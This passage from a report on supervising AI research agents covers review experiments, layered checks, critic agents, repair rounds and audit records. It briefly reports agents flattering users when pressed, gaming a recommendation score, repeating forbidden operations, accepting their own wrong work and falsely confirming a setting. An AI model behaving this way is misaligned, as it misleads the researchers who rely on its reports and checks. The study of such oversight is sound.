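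In an experiment run between February and November 2024, 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, using the original data and code, and then to look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and others were AI-led. People in the AI-led teams passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance, but were not allowed to read the article or look at the code or data.

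| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues considered the figure a lower bound even at the time, because a purpose-built system could have done better. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago.

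The AI-assisted teams matter more to a supervisor today. They had the same material to read as the teams without AI, plus ChatGPT, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these teams had weaker researchers. But the counts varied widely between teams, and the gap is only just significant before adjusting for team size, seniority and similar factors (p = 0.049, or 0.006 after adjusting). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some people may have shifted responsibility to the AI. A better model would find more errors but might also give people more reason to stop looking, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

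On average, the 103 teams missed 85% of the known errors. The teams without AI did best, but the published differences between the groups imply that even they missed roughly 78%.

AI help had the opposite effect in a small study by Queen and colleagues. The team planted 36 errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, and eight machine-learning researchers each spent an hour reviewing it. The four who could question an audit agent reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched planted errors. The other four reported 21, one of which matched.

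The groups differed in more than the audit agent. Its users also had the full research trace, while the others had only the paper and the code and could not use any AI tool. No group had the trace without the agent, or an ordinary chatbot without the trace. Each group also had only four people. With groups that small, everyone in one group would outscore everyone in the other about 3 times in 100 by chance alone.

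Even with the audit agent, participants found an average of only 3.5 of the 36 errors each. They had only an hour, and the team had already removed the easiest errors. Still, a laboratory should not expect one expert with a good tool to find most of the errors.

The two studies used models about two years apart, which may explain much of the contrast. The way people used the AI may also matter. The audit agent could point participants to the file behind a claim, and they could argue with the agent. For example, when it flagged a statistical error, one participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew the objection.

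### Must a reviewer be human?

If people miss this much, their value as reviewers is open to question. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 perspective by Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University, argues that nothing a reviewer contributes depends on the reviewer being human.

They reached this view after letting groups of agents work for weeks on optimisation and physical science. The agents produced 45 possible papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. Reviewing them all, at three working days each, would take one person more than seven months.

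Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that research has to be correct, new and useful, and that reviewers can check all three without knowing who or what produced the work. They judge reviews by the same standard, asking whether fewer serious errors remain afterwards. The fair comparison for AI reviewers is with actual human reviewers, who also miss errors and often disagree with one another.

In their own project, agents found every known error before a person looked at the work. In one case, an agent discovered that a checking program had accepted invalid steps, and rechecking cut the number of certified results from 269 to 188. This evidence is limited because no one has independently reviewed the same material, so any errors the agents missed would still be unknown.

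Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that human reviewers offer independence and accountability, which current agents lack. A person is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the worker, and a human reviewer who approves flawed work loses reputation.

They think other sources can provide both independence and a substitute for reputation. For independence, they suggest using a critic from another company, although they cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. In place of reputation, they propose that experts check a random sample of the claims an agent has approved, publish the error rate and repeat the check whenever the model changes. For example, if 60 sampled approvals contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 5%.

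One reply is that an error rate doesn't make anyone answerable for a particular mistake. The preprint server arXiv bars AI systems from authorship on the grounds that they can't take responsibility. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but he agreed with this reasoning and stated in the paper that he is fully responsible for its content. He adds that science would suffer if people published bad AI-written work and then blamed the model.

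Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that a person or an institution must be responsible for acting on a review. The remaining disagreement is about how much that person must read. They warn that people may approve more than they can read, and that outsiders can't tell whether someone who signed also reviewed the work. This is a good argument against requiring a human signature on everything. It also supports Schwartz's approach, since his statement has weight because he checked the calculations. A laboratory that wants its signatures to show that someone checked the work may have to release fewer results.

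The other reply is that reviewing takes judgment gained from working in a field. The computational biologist who used DiscoveryAgent often had to rewrite its first hypotheses before they addressed a meaningful biological question. The agent also emphasised results that passed strict statistical filters, so the biologist had to look at the rest of the data to decide what to pursue. In the same project, the agent reported that a class of genes was rich in possible drug targets. The team later found that the pattern weakened when they accounted for how much annotation each gene already had, which the agent had not considered. Audit agents helped with that reanalysis, though, so the example partly supports both sides.

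Gusev and Bernal Neira would answer that one model's failure is evidence only about that model at that time. This is a fair point about the shadow evaluations, which used models from mid-2026. It applies less well to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what the ecologist learned by visiting her streams. Her advantage did not come from being human, since a model could have used the same facts, but it would have needed her to supply them.

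The claim may well be right in principle, but that doesn't mean a laboratory can do without experts now. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves propose moving a type of result from human to agent review only when audits in that field show that agents judge it at least as well as humans do. The evidence so far gives good reason to keep experts on decisions about the central method, the most serious objection and when to abandon an approach.

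### What to ask and what to show

An expert who gets the whole research trace will run out of time before reaching the important parts. It is better to prepare a short packet around a few questions:

| Question for the expert | Material to show |
|---|---|
| Does the central formula or design fit this system, or did the worker borrow it from another? | The formula or design, with its derivation, source and assumptions |
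| Which standard checks in this field has nobody run? | The checks so far, with their results |
| Would the conclusion hold for data that the worker did not choose? | A plot of the raw data, how the worker selected them and what it left out |
| Is the overall size of the result plausible? | Units, conventions and rates, with one case worked through from input to output |
| What else could produce this pattern? | Comparison groups and background such as a site map |
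| Which objection would sink the result, and did the worker answer it with evidence or only with a caveat? | The critics' findings and the worker's responses |
| Is this approach still worth pursuing? | Abandoned ideas, the evidence against each one, and the time and money left |

The last question must come before there is a draft. Both agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, so the worker should have to ask before it drops or narrows the approved research question. The question about the central design should also come early, at a point like HLER's method gate.

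It may help if the expert examines the design and raw data and writes down any concerns before reading the critics' findings or asking an AI. The expert can then use an audit agent to follow up each concern in the files. The Brodeur experiment suggests people with an AI assistant search less thoroughly for major errors, although it did not test this order of work.

The wording of a question also matters, because Schwartz found that Claude, if pressed long enough, would give the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. "Show me where this factor comes from" is therefore a better request than "Isn't this factor wrong?" The answer should cite a file or a line of code, and the expert should look up at least some of these references. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz kept asking it to check again until it found nothing new.

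For the river study, the packet could fit on two pages. It would contain the regression formula, a plot of temperature against shade for every site, a map with altitudes, and a list of the eight sites the worker dropped. The ecologist could probably see from the map within a minute that most of the shaded sites are in the hills.

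## Ordering the checks, settling disagreements and knowing when to stop

The usual order is quick tests first, then the critic, then the expert. Tests take almost no effort to repeat and give the same result each time. The critic can read everything quickly, but someone has to sort out its false alarms. Expert time is the scarcest, and an expert who is busy correcting numbers may never get to checking the method. If the ecologist found a mistake in her two-page packet that a script could have caught, such as the wrong site count, she would have to send the packet back and read a new version later.

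Quilt, a data-management company, recommends the same order for coding agents in a September 2026 blog post. This is practitioners' advice, not a measured result. The HLER ablation gives it some indirect support, because fixed code reduced failures more clearly than gates did.

### What gets through three checks

Suppose the tests catch 60 of a draft's 100 errors, the critic catches 70% of the rest, and the expert catches 30% of what remains. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a critic that catches only 30% of the errors the tests missed.

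| | Critic catches 70% of the rest | Critic catches 30% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by tests | 60 | 60 |
| Caught by the critic | 28 | 12 |
| Caught by the expert | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Errors left | 8.4 | 19.6 |

The same critic could produce either column. Suppose a laboratory plants 100 errors and the critic finds 70. If the critic's misses were independent of the tests' misses, it would find 70% of the 40 errors that the tests miss, or 28. But tests and critics are both good at catching wrong numbers and broken code, and both can miss a bad assumption. A critic that finds 58 of the 60 errors the tests catch, and only 12 of the other 40, also has a recall of 70%. In that case, shared misses, like those Litvak measured between models, account for the whole difference between 8.4 and 19.6.

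The useful figure is the critic's recall on errors that the tests miss. To measure it, a laboratory can plant errors, run the tests and calculate what share of the missed errors the critic finds.

The order of the checks doesn't change how many errors are left here. If the expert went first and caught 30% of all the errors, with the other rates unchanged, 8.4 would still be left (100 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3). But the expert would have to deal with 30 errors instead of three or four. In practice, fixes can also introduce new errors, so the tests should run again after every change, including changes the expert asked for.

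### When to change the order

If the question is wrong, every test and review of the later work is wasted. An expert should therefore approve the question and the central method before other work begins, as at HLER's first two gates. An AI critic is unlikely to catch a wrong question. In each of Fujimura's runs, the critic raised 21 to 26 points and changed how the agent measured or compared something, but it never changed which research question the agent pursued.

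Expensive empirical tests, such as laboratory measurements and long training runs, are the other exception. A critic should look for faults before anyone runs these tests.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at Amazon, where agents ran more than 220 experiments in twelve weeks to improve two book recommendation systems. The team started from AutoResearch, a script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a model edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change if a score on held-out data improves. Each run in System A took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. A run in System B took 6 to 52 minutes on one processor and cost about 760 times less.

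System A had three agents. The Researcher, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the training script. The Code Fixer, on Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the script before it ran to remove faults that would waste the run. The Criticizer, also on Opus 4.6, suggested a new direction in two to five sentences, but only when progress stalled.

An earlier version had a reviewer that described bugs and left the Researcher to fix them. This reviewer returned unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the Researcher put the same forbidden file operation back into the code six times. The Code Fixer corrected 14 faults in one pass on its first use. One of these faults would have made a job meant for eight processors run on just one for more than ten hours. But the rewritten script goes straight to training, so nobody reviews the Code Fixer's changes. That may be acceptable for memory faults, but a critic that can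 silently change a statistical method is much riskier.

System B had no such gate and automatically went back to the previous version if a run failed. Chandran and colleagues conclude that teams should prevent failures when runs are expensive and undo them when runs are cheap, but they stress that this conclusion rests on only two systems.

Both systems had similar problems:

| Failure | System A (over 60 runs) | System B (over 150 runs) |
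|---|---|---|
| Crashes and other infrastructure faults | 18% of runs | 37% in the worst series |
| Repeating experiments that had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Small changes in an exhausted direction | 5 or more runs in a row | 5 or more runs in a row |
| Choosing experiments without weighing their cost | Compute lost in each crash | 10 runs wasted |
| Pursuing the score without questioning it | Not applicable (one score) | None of 15 series met all three criteria |

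Written instructions did not prevent these failures. System B's notes included an instruction not to train for 100 epochs (passes through the data), yet the agent tried this at least six times. The agent also learned to raise its main score by splitting books into ever smaller groups, many of which became too small to be useful. People had to add other measures because the agent never checked whether the score was the right one.

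System A's main score was how often its six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. It rose from 4.17% with the Researcher alone to 5.48% with the Code Fixer added and 6.90% with all three agents. But the team added the agents one after another, so the later set-ups also benefited from everything learned earlier. The 6.90% is also the best result from 11 evaluation dates, which averaged 6.18%. The Criticizer's clearest success was suggesting a change to the model's input data, after which the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three runs.

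### Checking each step before the next

An error in data preparation affects the estimates, the figures and the conclusions. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this kind of effect in software. They took 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and gave them to ten coding agents. Each request started a new conversation, in which the agent worked on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, and the agents never saw the results.

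The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of its chains. Most of the drop occurs because each request in a chain is another chance to fail. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would get through 20 unrelated requests without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In the experiment, agents got through 39% of chains without a failure, and in some others they happened to repair the damage before the end.

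The better evidence for checking every step comes from giving agents the same request on different starting code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the code contained an unnoticed mistake than when they started from the developers' correct version. Who had written the code hardly mattered, since agents did only about one point worse with their own earlier code than with the developers' when their own had passed the hidden tests.

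The agents usually submitted work because their own tests passed. Having a second agent check the work helped little. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models to accept or reject finished implementations, half of them wrong, the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

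This comes close to measuring the figure used in the layered calculation, because the authors' own tests had mostly failed to catch these errors. Opus 5.5, the best of the ten at telling correct work from incorrect, caught only about 23% of them. The same model found 96% of the planted errors in Rust's clinical trials. The tasks are very different, but a laboratory that used 96% in the calculation could badly underestimate how many errors get through.

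The experiment also tested models on their own real mistakes. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. These results directly support using a critic from another company, at least for these models.

Most of the projects were small, and software differs from research. Research errors may well last longer, since few studies have a hidden test after every step. Quilt suggests reviewing work in blocks that each have a stated purpose and a checkable outcome, such as one step of an analysis with its check. It adds that nobody has published how the cost and the number of missed errors change with block size.

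### Which check prevails

If the worker and the critic disagree about whether a number matches its file or a result is within tolerance, someone should rerun the check and accept the outcome, whatever either model argues. If the worker says the test itself is wrong, for example because a reference value is out of date, the expert decides and records any change before anyone reruns the test.

In a dispute about whether the code follows the plan, the side that can point to the relevant line or show the result of a rerun should win. The expert decides whether the plan suits the question and whether an assumption holds for these streams, even when both models agree. A passing test can't overrule an objection to the method, because it covers only the quantity it measures. This division is reasoned from what each check can detect and still needs testing.

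Some evidence supports requiring proof from both sides. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent reviewed code changes and a second agent challenged the review until the two agreed. In one case, the second agent raised a real bug but gave in when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the final review omitted the bug. Over 100 code changes, the pair had an F1 of 0.457 against human reviewers' comments, lower than the 0.495 of a single reviewing agent.

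Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions. The second agent had to cite code against a finding or admit that it could not, and the reviewer had to support a challenged finding with code or drop it. F1 rose to 0.533. They tested the new instructions only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on the same 100 changes that had exposed the problem, so the gain may be smaller with other models or code changes, but the rule takes almost no effort to adopt.

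### How many rounds

Repeated reviews of unchanged work mostly add noise. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code, each with five planted errors. In its first review, the model found 2.6 of the five errors on average and raised 5.2 false alarms. After it asked the author questions and reviewed the work again, the totals rose to 3.0 and 8.5, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. F1 was lower still, at 0.263, when the second review took place in a fresh session without the questions.

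A program matched the findings to the planted errors, so it may have miscounted some. It also counted repeated findings against the model, but precision still falls from about 0.34 to 0.26 without them. Song's second review repeated a general search for errors, so the result doesn't rule out that a second pass with a different task, such as working through a checklist, could help.

Repairs are different, because the work changes between rounds. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 only that verification had failed, it fixed 30% of its failures in one round, 44% after three and 54% after eight. When they named the failing tests, it fixed 46% in one round. Kimi K3 followed almost the same pattern, and for both models no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. A cap of three or four rounds therefore seems reasonable, and the first message should say exactly what failed.

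Repairs can also break working features. When all ten agents got one repair round after each failure, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, but the share of chains in which a working feature broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points. False alarms did less harm. In a separate trial with two GPT models, about 98% of unnecessary repair rounds left correct work passing. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, though rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit.

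A rising review score is a poor reason to keep revising. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models write small data-science studies and grade one another's work. Scores rose by an average of 13 percentage points after the first revision and 5 after the second. But repeated scores from the same grader for the same submission differed by almost 4 points, and about half of the score changes in each round were within the grader's own variation. Sixteen of the 147 runs ended with a lower score than they started with. Of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 21 projects, 17 ran before revision and 12 ran afterward.

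Some of the improvement came from having more time. Models other than the writer gave projects revised with feedback an average of 73%, and those revised without any 65%. Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project. Only one, replacing real data with simulated data, lowered the score much. A supervisor who waits for the score to level off may therefore stop with most of the errors still there.

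More rounds of revision are also unlikely to improve a weak idea much. In the early version of HLER, Zhu and Wang found that the reviewer agent's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over two or three revisions, but while clarity gained 2.1 points, novelty gained only 0.3. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that translates published mathematics into Lean. Its reviewer sent back 11 of 14 sections at least once and accepted all of them within four rounds. The paper acknowledges that this shows the review affected the work, but not that the reviewer's decisions were accurate.

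### When to call in a person

After the 33 stalled sessions on CLAX-PT, Nguyen suggested calling in a person after 5 to 10 sessions without steady progress. In Amazon's System A, the Criticizer stepped in if the best score had improved by less than 8% over five runs. The team found that a window of three runs reacted to noise and a window of eight wasted too much computing. Each of these thresholds comes from experience with a single project. A supervisor should also consider how long each attempt takes, because five failed runs take 75 hours at 15 hours each but only 50 minutes at ten minutes each.

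Some disputes should go to a person immediately. Quilt advises escalating when the two agents disagree about the criteria rather than the work. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) can pause when the same evidence supports competing conclusions, when the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or when more work would add little. In the mode with these pauses, it stops after five cycles by default. These are design choices, and nobody has tested whether they are right.

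If the worker and the critic agree on a false claim, no dispute arises to trigger escalation. Random audits, which Gusev and Bernal Neira propose, can catch some of these cases. Suppose a laboratory has accepted 200 claims and an expert checks 30 of them at random. If three are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. The true rate may be higher because experts miss errors too. The sample must come from the accepted claims, because reviewing the claims the critic flagged would not reveal the errors it missed. If an audit finds too many errors, that type of claim should go back to human review.

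The evidence for these rules varies widely:

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Run cheap tests, then the critic, then the expert | Practitioners' advice |
| Review expensive runs first, undo cheap ones afterwards | Experience with two systems at one company |
| Check each step before building on it | Measured in software |
| Require evidence for objections and replies | Measured on 100 code reviews |
| Tell the worker which test failed | Measured with two models |
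| Don't repeat the same review of unchanged work | Measured with one model |
| Stop after three or four repair rounds | Gains measured with two models, exact cap a judgment |
| Call in a person after about five failed attempts | Experience with single projects |
| Send disputes about criteria to a person | Practitioners' advice |
| Audit a random sample of accepted claims | Proposal |

### Records for judging the arrangement later

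*AI Agents as a Research Team* (Gebran and Bentley, 2026) shows how incomplete records can leave the cause of an improvement unclear. An orchestrator agent and eight specialists built a neural network that predicts the spectra of stars. The agents noticed that one evaluation had scaled the data differently from the training run. With matching scaling, the average error dropped from about 0.024 to 0.003681. But the two evaluations also used different numerical precision, and it's impossible to tell from the surviving account how much of the drop came from each change.

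That account relies on a summary the orchestrator wrote afterwards, without the underlying conversations. It therefore can't show how often the agents' checks worked or how much time the scientists spent. Gebran and Bentley also warn that an internal label such as "PASS" doesn't replace verifying the calculations.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) could answer more of these questions because it drew on complete records. One scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents that measured tiny crystals with X-rays, analysed the results and chose where to measure next. The system saved every message, and an audit agent used this record to trace who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Across the three experiments, 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

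In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was 0.01 mm. The scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then corrected the code. A record of the settings alone would not have revealed the error. The full transcripts can show who caught an error, but only if someone caught it. The audit relied on AI labels, and a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of the sampled chains of events.

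A laboratory should keep:

- every verdict, with the exact version of the work it covers and the model and instructions behind it
- every finding, including those the worker rejected, with the worker's reasons and evidence
- who introduced, caught and fixed each error, as far as anyone can tell
- what the expert saw, how long the review took and what the expert decided
- every error that turns up after release, with the checks it had passed.

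Quilt suggests tracking how often a person overturns the critic, how many errors escape for each block size, and how many tokens the reviews use. Audits and errors found after release are especially valuable because they are the only evidence of errors that every check missed. After a few projects, the laboratory can replace the invented 60%, 70% and 30% with its own rates and see which check most needs improvement.
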